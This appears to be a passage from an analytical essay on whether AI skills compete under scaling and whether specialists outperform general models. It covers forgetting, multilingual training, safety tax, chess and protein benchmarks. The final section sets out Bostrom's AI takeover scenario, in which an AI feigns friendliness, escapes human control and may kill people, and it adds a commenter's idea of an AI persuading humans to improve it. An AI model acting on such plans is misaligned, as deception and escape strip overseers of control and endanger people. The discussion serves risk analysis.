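The order of training matters too. If the builders train on A and then only on B, $w$ moves from 1 to −1, and the error on A rises from 0 to 4, much higher than it was at the compromise. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Mixing some examples of A into the later training (*replay*) would bring $w$ back towards 0.

*RL's Razor* (2025) measured the conflict between learning a new task and retaining an older one in a small image-recognition experiment. The older task was recognising items of clothing. At each step of training on the new task, the researchers compared the update to the model with the direction that would increase its error on the older task. Updates that caused larger changes in the model's outputs on the new task tended to match that harmful direction more closely.

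Tasks can also help each other. If the best value of $w$ were 1 for both tasks, training on either would improve both. Real tasks usually share some structure but conflict elsewhere. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, have related words that they spell differently. Experiments measure the net effect, which can change as models grow.

### Speech and text

The clearest case of competition turning into mutual benefit comes from Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*. They ran over 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, code and molecules, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters. They converted everything into tokens, so that one model could learn to predict any of it. For a model that trains on equal amounts of two kinds of data, $i$ and $j$, their formula for the loss amounts to

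$$L_{ij} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{ij} + \frac{A_{ij}}{N^{\alpha_{ij}}} + \frac{B_{ij}}{D^{\beta_{ij}}}$$

The first term is the average loss of two separate models of the same size, one for each kind of data. The other three terms are the interaction between the two kinds of data. $C_{ij}$ is the most that they can help each other, and the last two terms are the competition between them, which declines as the number of parameters $N$ and the number of tokens $D$ increase. If the competition adds 0.15 to the loss and $C_{ij}$ is 0.10, the joint model's loss is 0.05 higher than the separate models' average. If increasing $N$ and $D$ cuts the competition to 0.06, the joint model's loss is 0.04 lower.

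Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. For speech and text, it predicted that the model needing the least compute to match the average performance of separate speech and text models would have 28.35 billion parameters and train on 45.12 billion tokens. They tested this by training a model with 30 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens, and it did better than that average, as predicted.

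This result implies a specialist premium of about 2 on average. Aghajanyan and colleagues define breaking even as matching separate models that see the same amount of each kind of data. The joint model processes both kinds, so it uses about twice as much compute as either specialist. The premium is higher for smaller joint models and lower for larger ones, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce.

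The formula couldn't have revealed a threshold, because its competition terms can only shrink as models grow, so it wouldn't predict a new conflict that began at, say, 100 billion parameters. The 30-billion-parameter model is better evidence because its results could have contradicted the prediction, but it is a single model and covers only one of the seven pairs the researchers studied. The loss is also an average over speech and text, so one could have got worse while the other improved.

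The training runs also showed other signs of competition. In one model with 2.7 billion parameters, progress on speech stopped for about 15,000 steps while the overall loss kept falling. These pauses were rarer in larger models, but sudden spikes in the size of the updates, a sign of unstable training, were more common in larger models and in pairs of data types that competed more. Even so, in the largest speech and text model, the benefits of training on both offset the competition.

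### The curse of multilinguality

Languages make a good test case because researchers can add them to a model and measure each one separately. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that going from 7 to 15 languages improved the model, especially in languages with little text, such as Swahili. Adding more languages after that made it worse at all of them, a decline they called the *curse of multilinguality*. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

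This looks like a threshold in the number of languages for a model of fixed size. When Conneau and colleagues made the model wider, a version with 30 languages did as well as the one with 7. A still wider version with 100 languages did worse, which they attributed to its vocabulary of 150,000 tokens being too small for so many languages. In a separate test, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and shrank the rest of the model to keep the total number of parameters the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, so the original model could have done better without being larger.

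Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. For a model that trains equally on $K$ languages, with $D$ tokens for each, they estimated that the loss in each language is

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest possible loss. The positive exponent means that more languages put more strain on the model's parameters, while the negative one means that the model needs less text in each language. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 3.8 times the compute. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times the compute.

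Longpre and colleagues found that the loss penalty for extra languages shrinks in larger models. But by their formula, covering $r$ times as many languages always multiplies the necessary compute by $r^{0.97}$. A model for 50 languages therefore needs about 44 times as much compute as a model for one to reach any given level of performance. The two findings are compatible because reducing the loss by a given amount takes a proportionally larger increase in compute when the loss is already low. For example, if the avoidable part of the loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute, a gap of 0.2 between two small models can represent the same ratio of compute as a gap of 0.1 between two models trained with ten times as much.

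The premium stays the same at every level, as the constant trade-off predicts. This is weaker evidence against a threshold than it looks, because the formula guarantees a constant premium. But the formula fits the data well up to 8 billion parameters, so a sharp increase in the premium within that range is unlikely.

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on pairs of languages. If two languages neither help nor hinder each other, a model that divides its training equally needs twice as many tokens to match a single-language model. Pairs with the same script needed about 2.23 times as many on average, and pairs with different scripts about 2.39. But the most closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. The results improved as models got larger but worsened as training went on.

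Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, found a similar effect of longer training. They compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on the same 12 plus 188 others, keeping the amount of text in each of the original 12 the same. At the largest size, 590 million active parameters, the 200-language models did better on the original 12 at first but fell behind as training continued.

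This result looks the most like a threshold, because the extra languages helped at first and competed later. But giving the models more capacity delayed the turning point. In mixture-of-experts models, which store more parameters in total, it came after about 2.7 times as much training compute. With 32 experts, the average penalty for the extra languages was 83% lower than in a model without separate experts. In three repeated comparisons at one model size, the reduction was between 66% and 84%.

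So the effect of extra compute on competition between skills depends on how developers use it. Making a model larger gives it more capacity for skills, while training it for longer fills the capacity it already has. A developer who trains a small model on more text, perhaps to keep it cheap to run, is more likely to see skills compete than one who also makes the model larger.

Averages can hide losses here too. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, restoring average performance on the original 50 took 1.92 times the original compute, and performance on 32 of them was still worse than before. With 2.32 times the original compute, performance on all 50 was at least as good as before, so the losses were avoidable, which is consistent with the weak form.

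More data is not always a substitute for a larger model. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that turn informal spelling into standard spelling. For models of a fixed size, performance peaked on average at two or three languages and then fell by about 40% by 12 languages, even though each added language increased the total data.

But the capacity a model needs may grow slowly as languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra space than going from 10 to 100. The proof shows that a model could arrange its representations this way, but not that training will find that arrangement. In the paper's experiments,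 real models did get worse as languages were added. This gap suggests that better training methods could reduce the decline.

### Adding a skill to a trained model

Developers usually build a language model in stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict a huge amount of text, and *fine-tuning* then improves particular skills. Fine-tuning can work by imitation, where the model learns to reproduce worked answers, or by *reinforcement learning*, where it writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

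Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained two versions on the same mathematical problems, one to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and the other with rewards for correct answers. The table shows average percentage scores on four tests of each kind.

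| Type of test | Before fine-tuning | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The published table gives 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Training by imitation lowered the model's score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3% and its coding score from 29.7% to 21.9%, even though its average for other reasoning rose. After reinforcement learning, the model was better on all 12 tests, which shows that it could improve at both mathematics and following instructions. The imitation results alone might have suggested that these two skills compete for the same resources.

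Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's outputs much more than reinforcement learning did, often in ways unrelated to the task. When they asked for a resignation email, imitation had substantially changed the model's preferences for 158 tokens in the answer, compared with only 14 for reinforcement learning. The 158 included many instances of "Wait", which is common in long mathematical reasoning. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that larger changes to a model's outputs tend to do more harm to older skills.

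The original model scored only 10% on a test of answering questions in conversation, so some of its gains from reinforcement learning may have come from learning to answer in the form the tests required. Among more than 20 released reasoning models, those trained with reinforcement learning also transferred their gains to other tasks more consistently than those trained by imitation. This transfer did not vary consistently with model size.

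Studies that look directly at forgetting and model size disagree. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that fine-tuning could erase up to 80% of the progress small models had made in pretraining, while larger models kept more. Mixing 1% of pretraining data into the fine-tuning data reduced the forgetting. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) fine-tuned models on different numbers of languages and found clear interference in the Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, but not in those with 1.7 billion or 8 billion.

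Other studies did not find that larger models generally forget less. In *RL's Razor*, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to answer science questions by imitation. The larger models started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off between the new task and the old ones. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across many skills and fine-tuning methods, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations.

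Some evidence also suggests that forgetting gets worse in larger models. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models lost more knowledge and reasoning ability, but *RL's Razor* cites what appears to be the same study as evidence that forgetting lessens with size. Comparing models is difficult partly because a larger model has more to lose. If two models start with scores of 45% and 60% and both score 40% after fine-tuning, the second has forgotten more but ends up no worse than the first.

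Much of this forgetting is avoidable. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that replaying pretraining data greatly reduced it. Larger models trained on fewer tokens were also easier to fine-tune, perhaps because they had more spare capacity to learn something new. That could also explain why languages compete less in larger models and more after long training.

### What safety training costs

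Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this can make them worse at reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the cost, known as the *safety tax*, as the drop in a model's reasoning performance $J_r$ when safety training changes its parameters from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$:

$$\text{tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\bigr)$$

The tax is the number of points a model's reasoning score drops after safety training. A fall from 70 to 64 is a tax of 6, and a rise counts as zero. Under this definition, the whole drop counts as an effect of safety training, although any extra training might cause some forgetting. Comparing the model with a copy given the same amount of extra training on unrelated material would show how much of the drop is specific to safety training.

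*Safety Tax* (2025) found that training models to reason made them less safe, and that safety training then restored their safety but lowered their reasoning scores on three benchmarks. Teaching the models to refuse outright made them safer than teaching them to reason about safety, but it lowered their reasoning scores more. The trade-off remained even in a model with 32 billion parameters.

These models learned to reason first and to be safe afterwards, and *Safety Tax* limits its conclusion to training in that order. Other methods of safety training reduce reasoning ability less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged, and another that uses shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples.

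Using reinforcement learning to make a model follow human preferences can also weaken its other skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found such training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Combining the parameters of different versions of a model was the best remedy, but a slight loss remained. None of this shows that the loss grows as models become more capable.

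### What developers report

Developers' own accounts show how they deal with competition between skills. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B could either reason at length before answering or answer directly, and Huan and colleagues used it as a teacher in both modes. The Qwen team trained separate "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions of its later vision models, formatting the training examples differently for each. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the team did this to meet different needs, which doesn't imply that one model couldn't do both well. The Chinese company DeepSeek later gave each of its two V4 models three levels of reasoning effort.

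OpenAI has admitted that its models' writing got worse with GPT-5.2. After users complained that it wrote less fluently than earlier models, especially GPT-4.5, chief executive Sam Altman told developers in January 2026, "I think we just screwed that up." Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately put technical skills first. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he described this as a trade-off over resources, not a permanent direction, and hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

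If Altman's explanation is right, this is an example of the weak form, since effort that went into coding and reasoning was not available for writing. It is not evidence for the strict form, because OpenAI hadn't tried and failed to improve everything together. It is not evidence for a threshold either, because companies have to set priorities at any level of capability. The models also differed in other ways, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from technical training.

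Some developers now train specialist models as a step towards a generalist. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni were trained this way. In a recent version, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains a separate model for each domain, using examples and then reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that domain. It then transfers their skills to a single model by *on-policy distillation*, in which the general model writes its own answers and is trained to make its choice of each token closer to the specialist's.

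Distillation replaced DeepSeek-V3.2's stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Because the specialists learn separately, updates for different domains don't interfere at that stage, but the final model still has to fit all of their skills into one set of parameters. If it matched every specialist of its own size, we would know that the skills can coexist and that the difficulty was learning them together. Even then, the developer would have used extra compute to train the specialists, as the weak form allows.

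The remaining loss is the gap between the general model and each specialist in the specialist's own domain. Suppose specialists in mathematics and coding each score 90 on their own tests, and the general model scores 88 on both. The 2-point gap could come from imperfect distillation or from the general model's limited capacity, and more training might close it. A gap that widened with each generation, despite more parameters and better distillation, would be much better evidence of a threshold. DeepSeek and Alibaba could measure this because they have both the specialists and the general model.

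### Which costs remain?

The losses in other skills that went away had mostly come from too few parameters or a poor choice of method. In larger models, learning speech and learning text no longer competed, and reinforcement learning improved mathematics without the losses in other skills that imitation caused. Replay and better safety training reduced forgetting but did not always eliminate it.

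Some trade-offs persist at every model size researchers have tested. Facts take up storage, and extra languages take extra compute. Training by imitation caused as much forgetting at 14 billion parameters as at 3 billion. These trade-offs don't begin at a high level of ability. There is also little sign that they get worse as models grow, apart from the disputed result on forgetting and the less stable training of large mixed models.

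The main gap in the evidence is scale. The largest model in any of these controlled comparisons has 32 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), another study of multilingual training, used models with 50 million to 1.46 billion parameters. None of these studies trains matched generalists and specialists at the scale of today's leading models, so they would not have detected a threshold above the sizes they tested.

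Another limitation is that the skills tested may be unusually easy to combine, because languages have a lot in common, and so do spoken and written English. Experiments on pretraining also tend to measure how well a model predicts text or speech, not how well it can design a drug or negotiate a contract. Huan and colleagues tested more varied skills, but they used one size of model in their controlled comparison and trained only on mathematical problems. Coding, scientific research and persuasion could still compete more as models get better at them.

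## Do specialist AI systems keep a lead over general ones?

General models have overtaken specialists at competitive programming, but they are still far behind at chess and predicting protein shapes. If systems had to specialise beyond some level of intelligence, specialists should pull further ahead as both kinds of system improve. No series of results shows this so far, and in chess the gap seems to have narrowed. These comparisons include much more capable models than the controlled training experiments do, but the specialist and general systems rarely have similar resources.

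### Where general models caught up

The best-documented case is from programming. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, compared a specialist with the general models that came before and after it. The earlier model was o1. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, OpenAI gave o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and called the result o1-ioi. Its engineers also designed a strategy for the contest:

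1. Split each problem into its subtasks, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model also generated, and group the programs that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups, with penalties for errors, and submit programs from the best ones.

The later general model, o3, had no such strategy. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The table also gives ratings from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

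| System | Codeforces rating | IOI score, 50 submissions per problem | IOI score, 10,000 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | – | – |
| o1-ioi (specialist) | 2214 | 213 | 362 |
| o3 (general) | 2724 | 396 | – |

The maximum IOI score was 600, and a gold medal required about 360. Under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, only o3 scored high enough for gold.

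Specialising helped. The extra training raised the Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807, and the strategy raised it further to 2214. But o3 did better still, and it had learned some similar tricks on its own, such as writing a slow, simple program to check that its faster program gave the same answers.

However, this compares an older specialist with a newer generalist. A specialist built from o3 might have beaten o3, just as o1-ioi beat o1. OpenAI says o3 had significantly more training compute than o1. Although nobody designed a contest strategy for o3, programming may still have been a large part of its training.

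In an earlier example, GPT-4 beat the specialist model BloombergGPT at financial tasks. Both models date from 2023 and are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In mathematics, the early leaders were also specialists. Google DeepMind tested two systems on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad: AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2. They solved four of the six problems, worth 28 of 42 points, but took two to three days, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). Two mathematicians marked the solutions for the company. In 2025, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, as Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports. The olympiad's markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while former medallists graded OpenAI's.

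In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their models had scored 42, the maximum, in the olympiad under the official marking process. Deedy Das, an investor, reported the same score for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, but Jurnalul notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked those answers. Axiom Math is a mathematics start-up, so a specialist seems to have tied with several generalists. The olympiad has become too easy to show which kind of system is better.

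### Where specialists still lead

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist was AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. General models remain very poor at this task. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four general models to write out the coordinates of the main chain of atoms in each of 180 proteins, without using tools. They compared the results with those of ESMFold, another specialist, on the same proteins. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the real shape.

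| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| ESMFold (specialist) | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 |
| A chain that turns at random | 0.14 |

General models can predict some features of a protein's structure from its sequence. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave several models the sequences of 12 proteins that had no close match among older published structures. Opus 5.5 correctly said whether each part of the chain formed a helix, a strand or neither 73% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 57%. The models also had to name pairs of amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. Of the pairs they named, 19% of Opus 5.5's and 37% of Claude Fable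 5.2's were correct, compared with 2% by chance. The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the Claude runs had access to outside tools.

The paper doesn't compare these models with specialists, but it cites a benchmark that does. In that benchmark, thirteen general models ranked variants of a protein by how well they expected each to perform in a laboratory test. The best general model beat most of the specialist programs that use only the protein's sequence, but did worse than the leading specialist.

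*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a specialist called QUEEN, which connects the neural network of a chess engine, Leela, to a small language model. QUEEN analyses the positions that would follow from three promising moves, and another model combines these analyses into an explanation of the original position. QUEEN then trains on the explanation so it can produce a similar one without the extra analysis. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

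Chess ratings predict results. A player rated $R_1$ should score, on average,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

points per game against a player rated $R_2$, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an average of 0.64. Bhaskar and colleagues put their models and several versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, on a single scale:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
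| Stockfish, examining 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN | 2697 |
| Stockfish, examining 1,000 positions per move | 2597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Stockfish, examining 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

QUEEN should therefore score about 0.95 per game against Gemini. Each model played only 32 games, so its rating could be wrong by 150 points or more, but a gap of almost 500 points is too large to be due to chance. Stockfish can also examine far more than 3,000 positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652 on a chess-engine list that uses a different scale.

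The specialist's lead was much smaller on chess puzzles, where QUEEN gave a sequence of moves without a serious mistake 69% of the time and Gemini 67%. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the general models better at explaining chess ideas, but it was one of the models being judged. Specialising doesn't guarantee good play, since C1-4B, another small language model trained for chess, lost all 32 of its games.

### Why do some specialists stay ahead?

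Whether a specialist system keeps its lead depends partly on how much its task has in common with other tasks. Many tasks train a general model to break a problem into steps and check its work, and these skills also help in programming contests. OpenAI found that o3 was much better than o1 both at contests and at fixing bugs in real software. Knowing how a knight moves or how a chain of amino acids folds helps with fewer other tasks, so a general model has to learn more of it separately.

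The form of the data matters too. Opus 5.5 could often identify which parts of a protein form helices, but its coordinates were little better than random. It may have lacked the knowledge to fit the parts together, or been unable to turn useful knowledge into hundreds of consistent coordinates. A folding program has a component designed to produce coordinates.

Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar problem in chess. When they replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, an early version of QUEEN fell from a rating of 1782 to 514. But *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama model, which is designed for text, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. A language model's design evidently doesn't prevent it from playing well, but it needs enough of the right training.

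Chess engines also use compute in a way that suits the game. Examining 1,000 positions per move instead of 100 raised Stockfish's rating by 512 points, slightly more than the gap between Gemini and QUEEN. Stockfish can examine a position with very little computation, while a model that reasons in words has to write out each line of play. Sol's explanations covered about 24 half-moves (turns by one player) on average, although its hidden reasoning may have covered more.

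### What do these results imply about the specialist premium?

The specialist premium, which is how many times as much compute a generalist needs to match a specialist, is hard to work out from these results. The systems rarely have equal scores, and companies seldom publish their training compute. But an unequal comparison can still set a lower or upper limit. If a specialist leads a generalist that used 1,000 times as much compute, the premium at the specialist's level is above 1,000. If a generalist that used 10 times as much compute overtakes a specialist, the premium at that level is below 10.

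The premium in chess may well be above 1,000. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that QUEEN has about a thousandth as many parameters as the leading general models. But the ratio of compute could be quite different, partly because QUEEN was built from a chess network and a language model that others had already trained. Even a premium of 1,000 would suggest a threshold only if the premium were lower among weaker players.

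Researchers could use an earlier version of QUEEN to measure how much more compute a general model takes to reach the same rating as a specialist. After two rounds of improvement, QUEEN was rated 2187, almost the same as Gemini, so dividing Gemini's training compute by the compute used to produce that version would give the ratio at a rating of about 2200. Testing whether the ratio rises with ability would also require a general model that plays at about 2700.

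Liu and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison, using two systems with the same training proteins and the same initial folding component. In one, information about the protein went straight to the folding component. In the other, called Calpha, it first passed through Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model that they had trained further on proteins. There was no clear difference for proteins of 100 to 299 amino acids. For those of 300 to 600, Calpha scored 0.03 to 0.16 lower on all three test sets.

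The general model's disadvantage grew with task difficulty, which looks a little like a threshold. But the two systems also differed in which parameters the researchers trained, for how long, and on how much of each protein at a time. Any of these differences could have caused the larger gap on harder tasks. The experiment also included only one size of general model.

### Calling a specialist as a tool

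A general model may not need to match specialists if it can use them. It can send a protein sequence to a folding program or a chess position to Stockfish and report the answer. It does as well as the specialist on every request it passes on correctly.

Using a tool doesn't change the model's parameters, so it avoids the interference that training can cause. Like modules that software can switch on and off, tools can refute the strict form of the claim but not the weak form, because building and running them still takes resources. This assumes that the tool counts as part of the system. If it doesn't, the claim can still be true of the model alone, but we would learn little from it about what the model can achieve in practice.

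Liu and colleagues point out, however, that a language model using a folding program as a tool can affect the program's prediction only through the inputs it accepts. If a biologist tells the model that a protein changes shape when it binds to a drug, but the program accepts only a sequence, the model can't use this information to improve the prediction. The Calpha project aims to remove this barrier by building protein folding into a general model, so that the model's reasoning can influence the shape it predicts.

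The project hasn't shown this benefit yet, and learning protein folding made the language model worse at other things. Its accuracy on 350 exam questions from many subjects fell from 77.4% to 70.3% after protein training. When the researchers reduced the share of general material in that training from 25% to 15%, accuracy fell about five more points and the model got no better at folding. Other training methods might reduce the loss, but calling an outside program would have avoided it.

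A general model can also write its own specialist program. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes chess engines that AI coding agents wrote. The best ones reached a rating of about 2100, and two of them beat an engine written by a person and rated 1820. The top chess engines are rated above 3500, but the experimenters kept to a modest budget and asked the agents only to improve the rating, without setting a target. A model with this ability doesn't have to be good at chess itself, because it can write a program that is.

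### Cheaper and restricted versions

Developers also sell several versions of their models, and customers may choose a smaller or narrower one for reasons unrelated to any limit on general ability. Many small versions are still general models, but cheaper. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from early 2026 at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing and persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-5.2 at all three.

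Google's smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, was about as good at chess as Gemini 3 Pro and better at poker. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 11 models at chess but eighth of ten at poker, apparently because it played too cautiously. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded 44% of the time, more often than any other model. Its uneven results may therefore come from excessive caution that more training could fix, and they don't show that skill at chess interfered with skill at poker.

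A true specialist can be the better choice because it is cheaper, even when a generalist is equally good. Bhaskar and colleagues report that a game with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort often cost over $15. At that price, a website running 10,000 games a day would pay more than $150,000 a day. A model as small as QUEEN would cost far less to run, so the site would probably choose it even if Sol played just as well.

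Restricted access can also create the appearance of specialisation. A developer might sell the public a version of a model that refuses to help with hacking, and offer the full version only to security companies. The public version would do badly on hacking tests because of the developer's policy, even if the underlying model were excellent at it.

To rule out these explanations, researchers should compare a specialist with an unrestricted general model at its best setting. Chess specialists still win this comparison, since Sol and Gemini lost to much cheaper programs even at high reasoning effort. But this doesn't show that the general models had reached a limit. Developers have little reason to train them intensively on chess, because Stockfish is free and most customers want something else.

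### Is the specialists' lead growing?

If systems had to specialise beyond a certain level of intelligence, specialists would have a clear lead only among strong systems, but in chess specialists have been ahead from the start. Deep Blue, a specialised computer, beat the world champion in 1997. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested general models and found that most couldn't reliably beat an opponent that chose its moves at random.

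Since then, general models have improved quickly. The highest rating Kolasani and colleagues found was about 758, for o3 at low reasoning effort, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 in 2026. The two studies used different scales and set-ups, so the real improvement could be much smaller than the gap between these ratings. Specialists improve slowly by comparison. Stockfish gained about 46 points in the 14 months between versions 16 and 17, according to *Chessformer* (2026), and a new type of network added over 100 points to Leela.

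Newer general models aren't always better at chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and the older o3 under the same conditions and rated GPT-5.2 slightly lower, although the difference could be due to chance. An earlier decline looks more serious. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 played at an estimated rating of 1700 to 1750, but in tests by Kolasani and colleagues, the later GPT-4o won only about 3% of its games against an opponent playing random moves and drew 90%.

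This could mean that OpenAI's models had lost an ability as they improved at other things, as the strict form predicts, but the tests were very different. GPT-3.5 predicted the next move, whereas GPT-4o had to ask for the board and choose its moves through a series of commands, without a record of the game so far. GPT-5.6 Sol has since reached 2071, so any loss was temporary.

The other fields don't show a growing lead either. In programming, a general model overtook the specialist within a generation, and in mathematics scores have reached the test's maximum. General models are getting better at reading protein sequences. Mungall and Joachimiak asked them which families parts of a protein belong to, and the number of proteins with at least one correct answer rose from 7 of 45 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 35 with Opus 5.5. But specialists may have improved too, and nobody in these studies measured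 both kinds of system repeatedly on the same protein test.

A better series would compare each successive general model with a new specialist built from it. OpenAI's results include only the first of these comparisons, in which o1-ioi led o1 by 541 rating points. If a specialist built from o3 with similar extra effort had led o3 by more than that, it would have been an early sign that specialising matters more as models become more capable.

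## What would a threshold change about catastrophic risk?

A threshold would matter most for scenarios in which a single AI system takes control of the world, because such a system would have to be very good at many things. Kelly dismissed AI takeover partly for this reason. But a threshold wouldn't stop a system with one dangerous skill from doing great harm, and it would help prevent a takeover only if it were below the level of ability that a takeover requires.

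### Bostrom's six superpowers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for a reading group on the book, summarises them:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind
- strategising, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
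- hacking, for stealing money and hardware, and also for escaping
- technology research, for making weapons and surveillance systems
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover

A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that could outwit any individual hacker might still not qualify.

The AI wouldn't need all six at the start. In Bostrom's scenario:

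1. Researchers build a "seed" AI, which gets better and better at helping to improve itself.
2. The AI becomes the main cause of its own improvement, and perhaps develops the superpowers it lacked.
3. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it has to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people first so that they can't resist.

The second stage turns a narrow system into a broad one. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first creating another kind of mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier post in the series, he thinks different forms of superintelligence have different direct reach but the same indirect reach, because each could eventually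 lead to the others.

An AI may not need to be good at AI research to become more capable. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a very persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI good at business or hacking could raise the money to pay them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's advantage over people to a person's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's advantage over a mouse. This objection applies whether or not there is a threshold.

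### Which steps would fail?

In the toy model, a threshold would make the second stage harder. Let one skill be AI research and the other persuasion, and suppose a takeover needs a score of 70 in both. Without a threshold, a budget of 70 would be enough. With a threshold at 60, the AI needs a budget of 80 when $c = 0$ and 100 when $c = 0.5$, and no budget is enough when $c = 1$.

The weak form therefore delays the danger without removing it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. At that rate, needing 100 units of compute instead of 70 would add about three months. Even if a general system needed 1,000 times as much compute as a specialist, which may be the right order of magnitude for chess, the delay would be only four to five years, though growth could slow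 before then.

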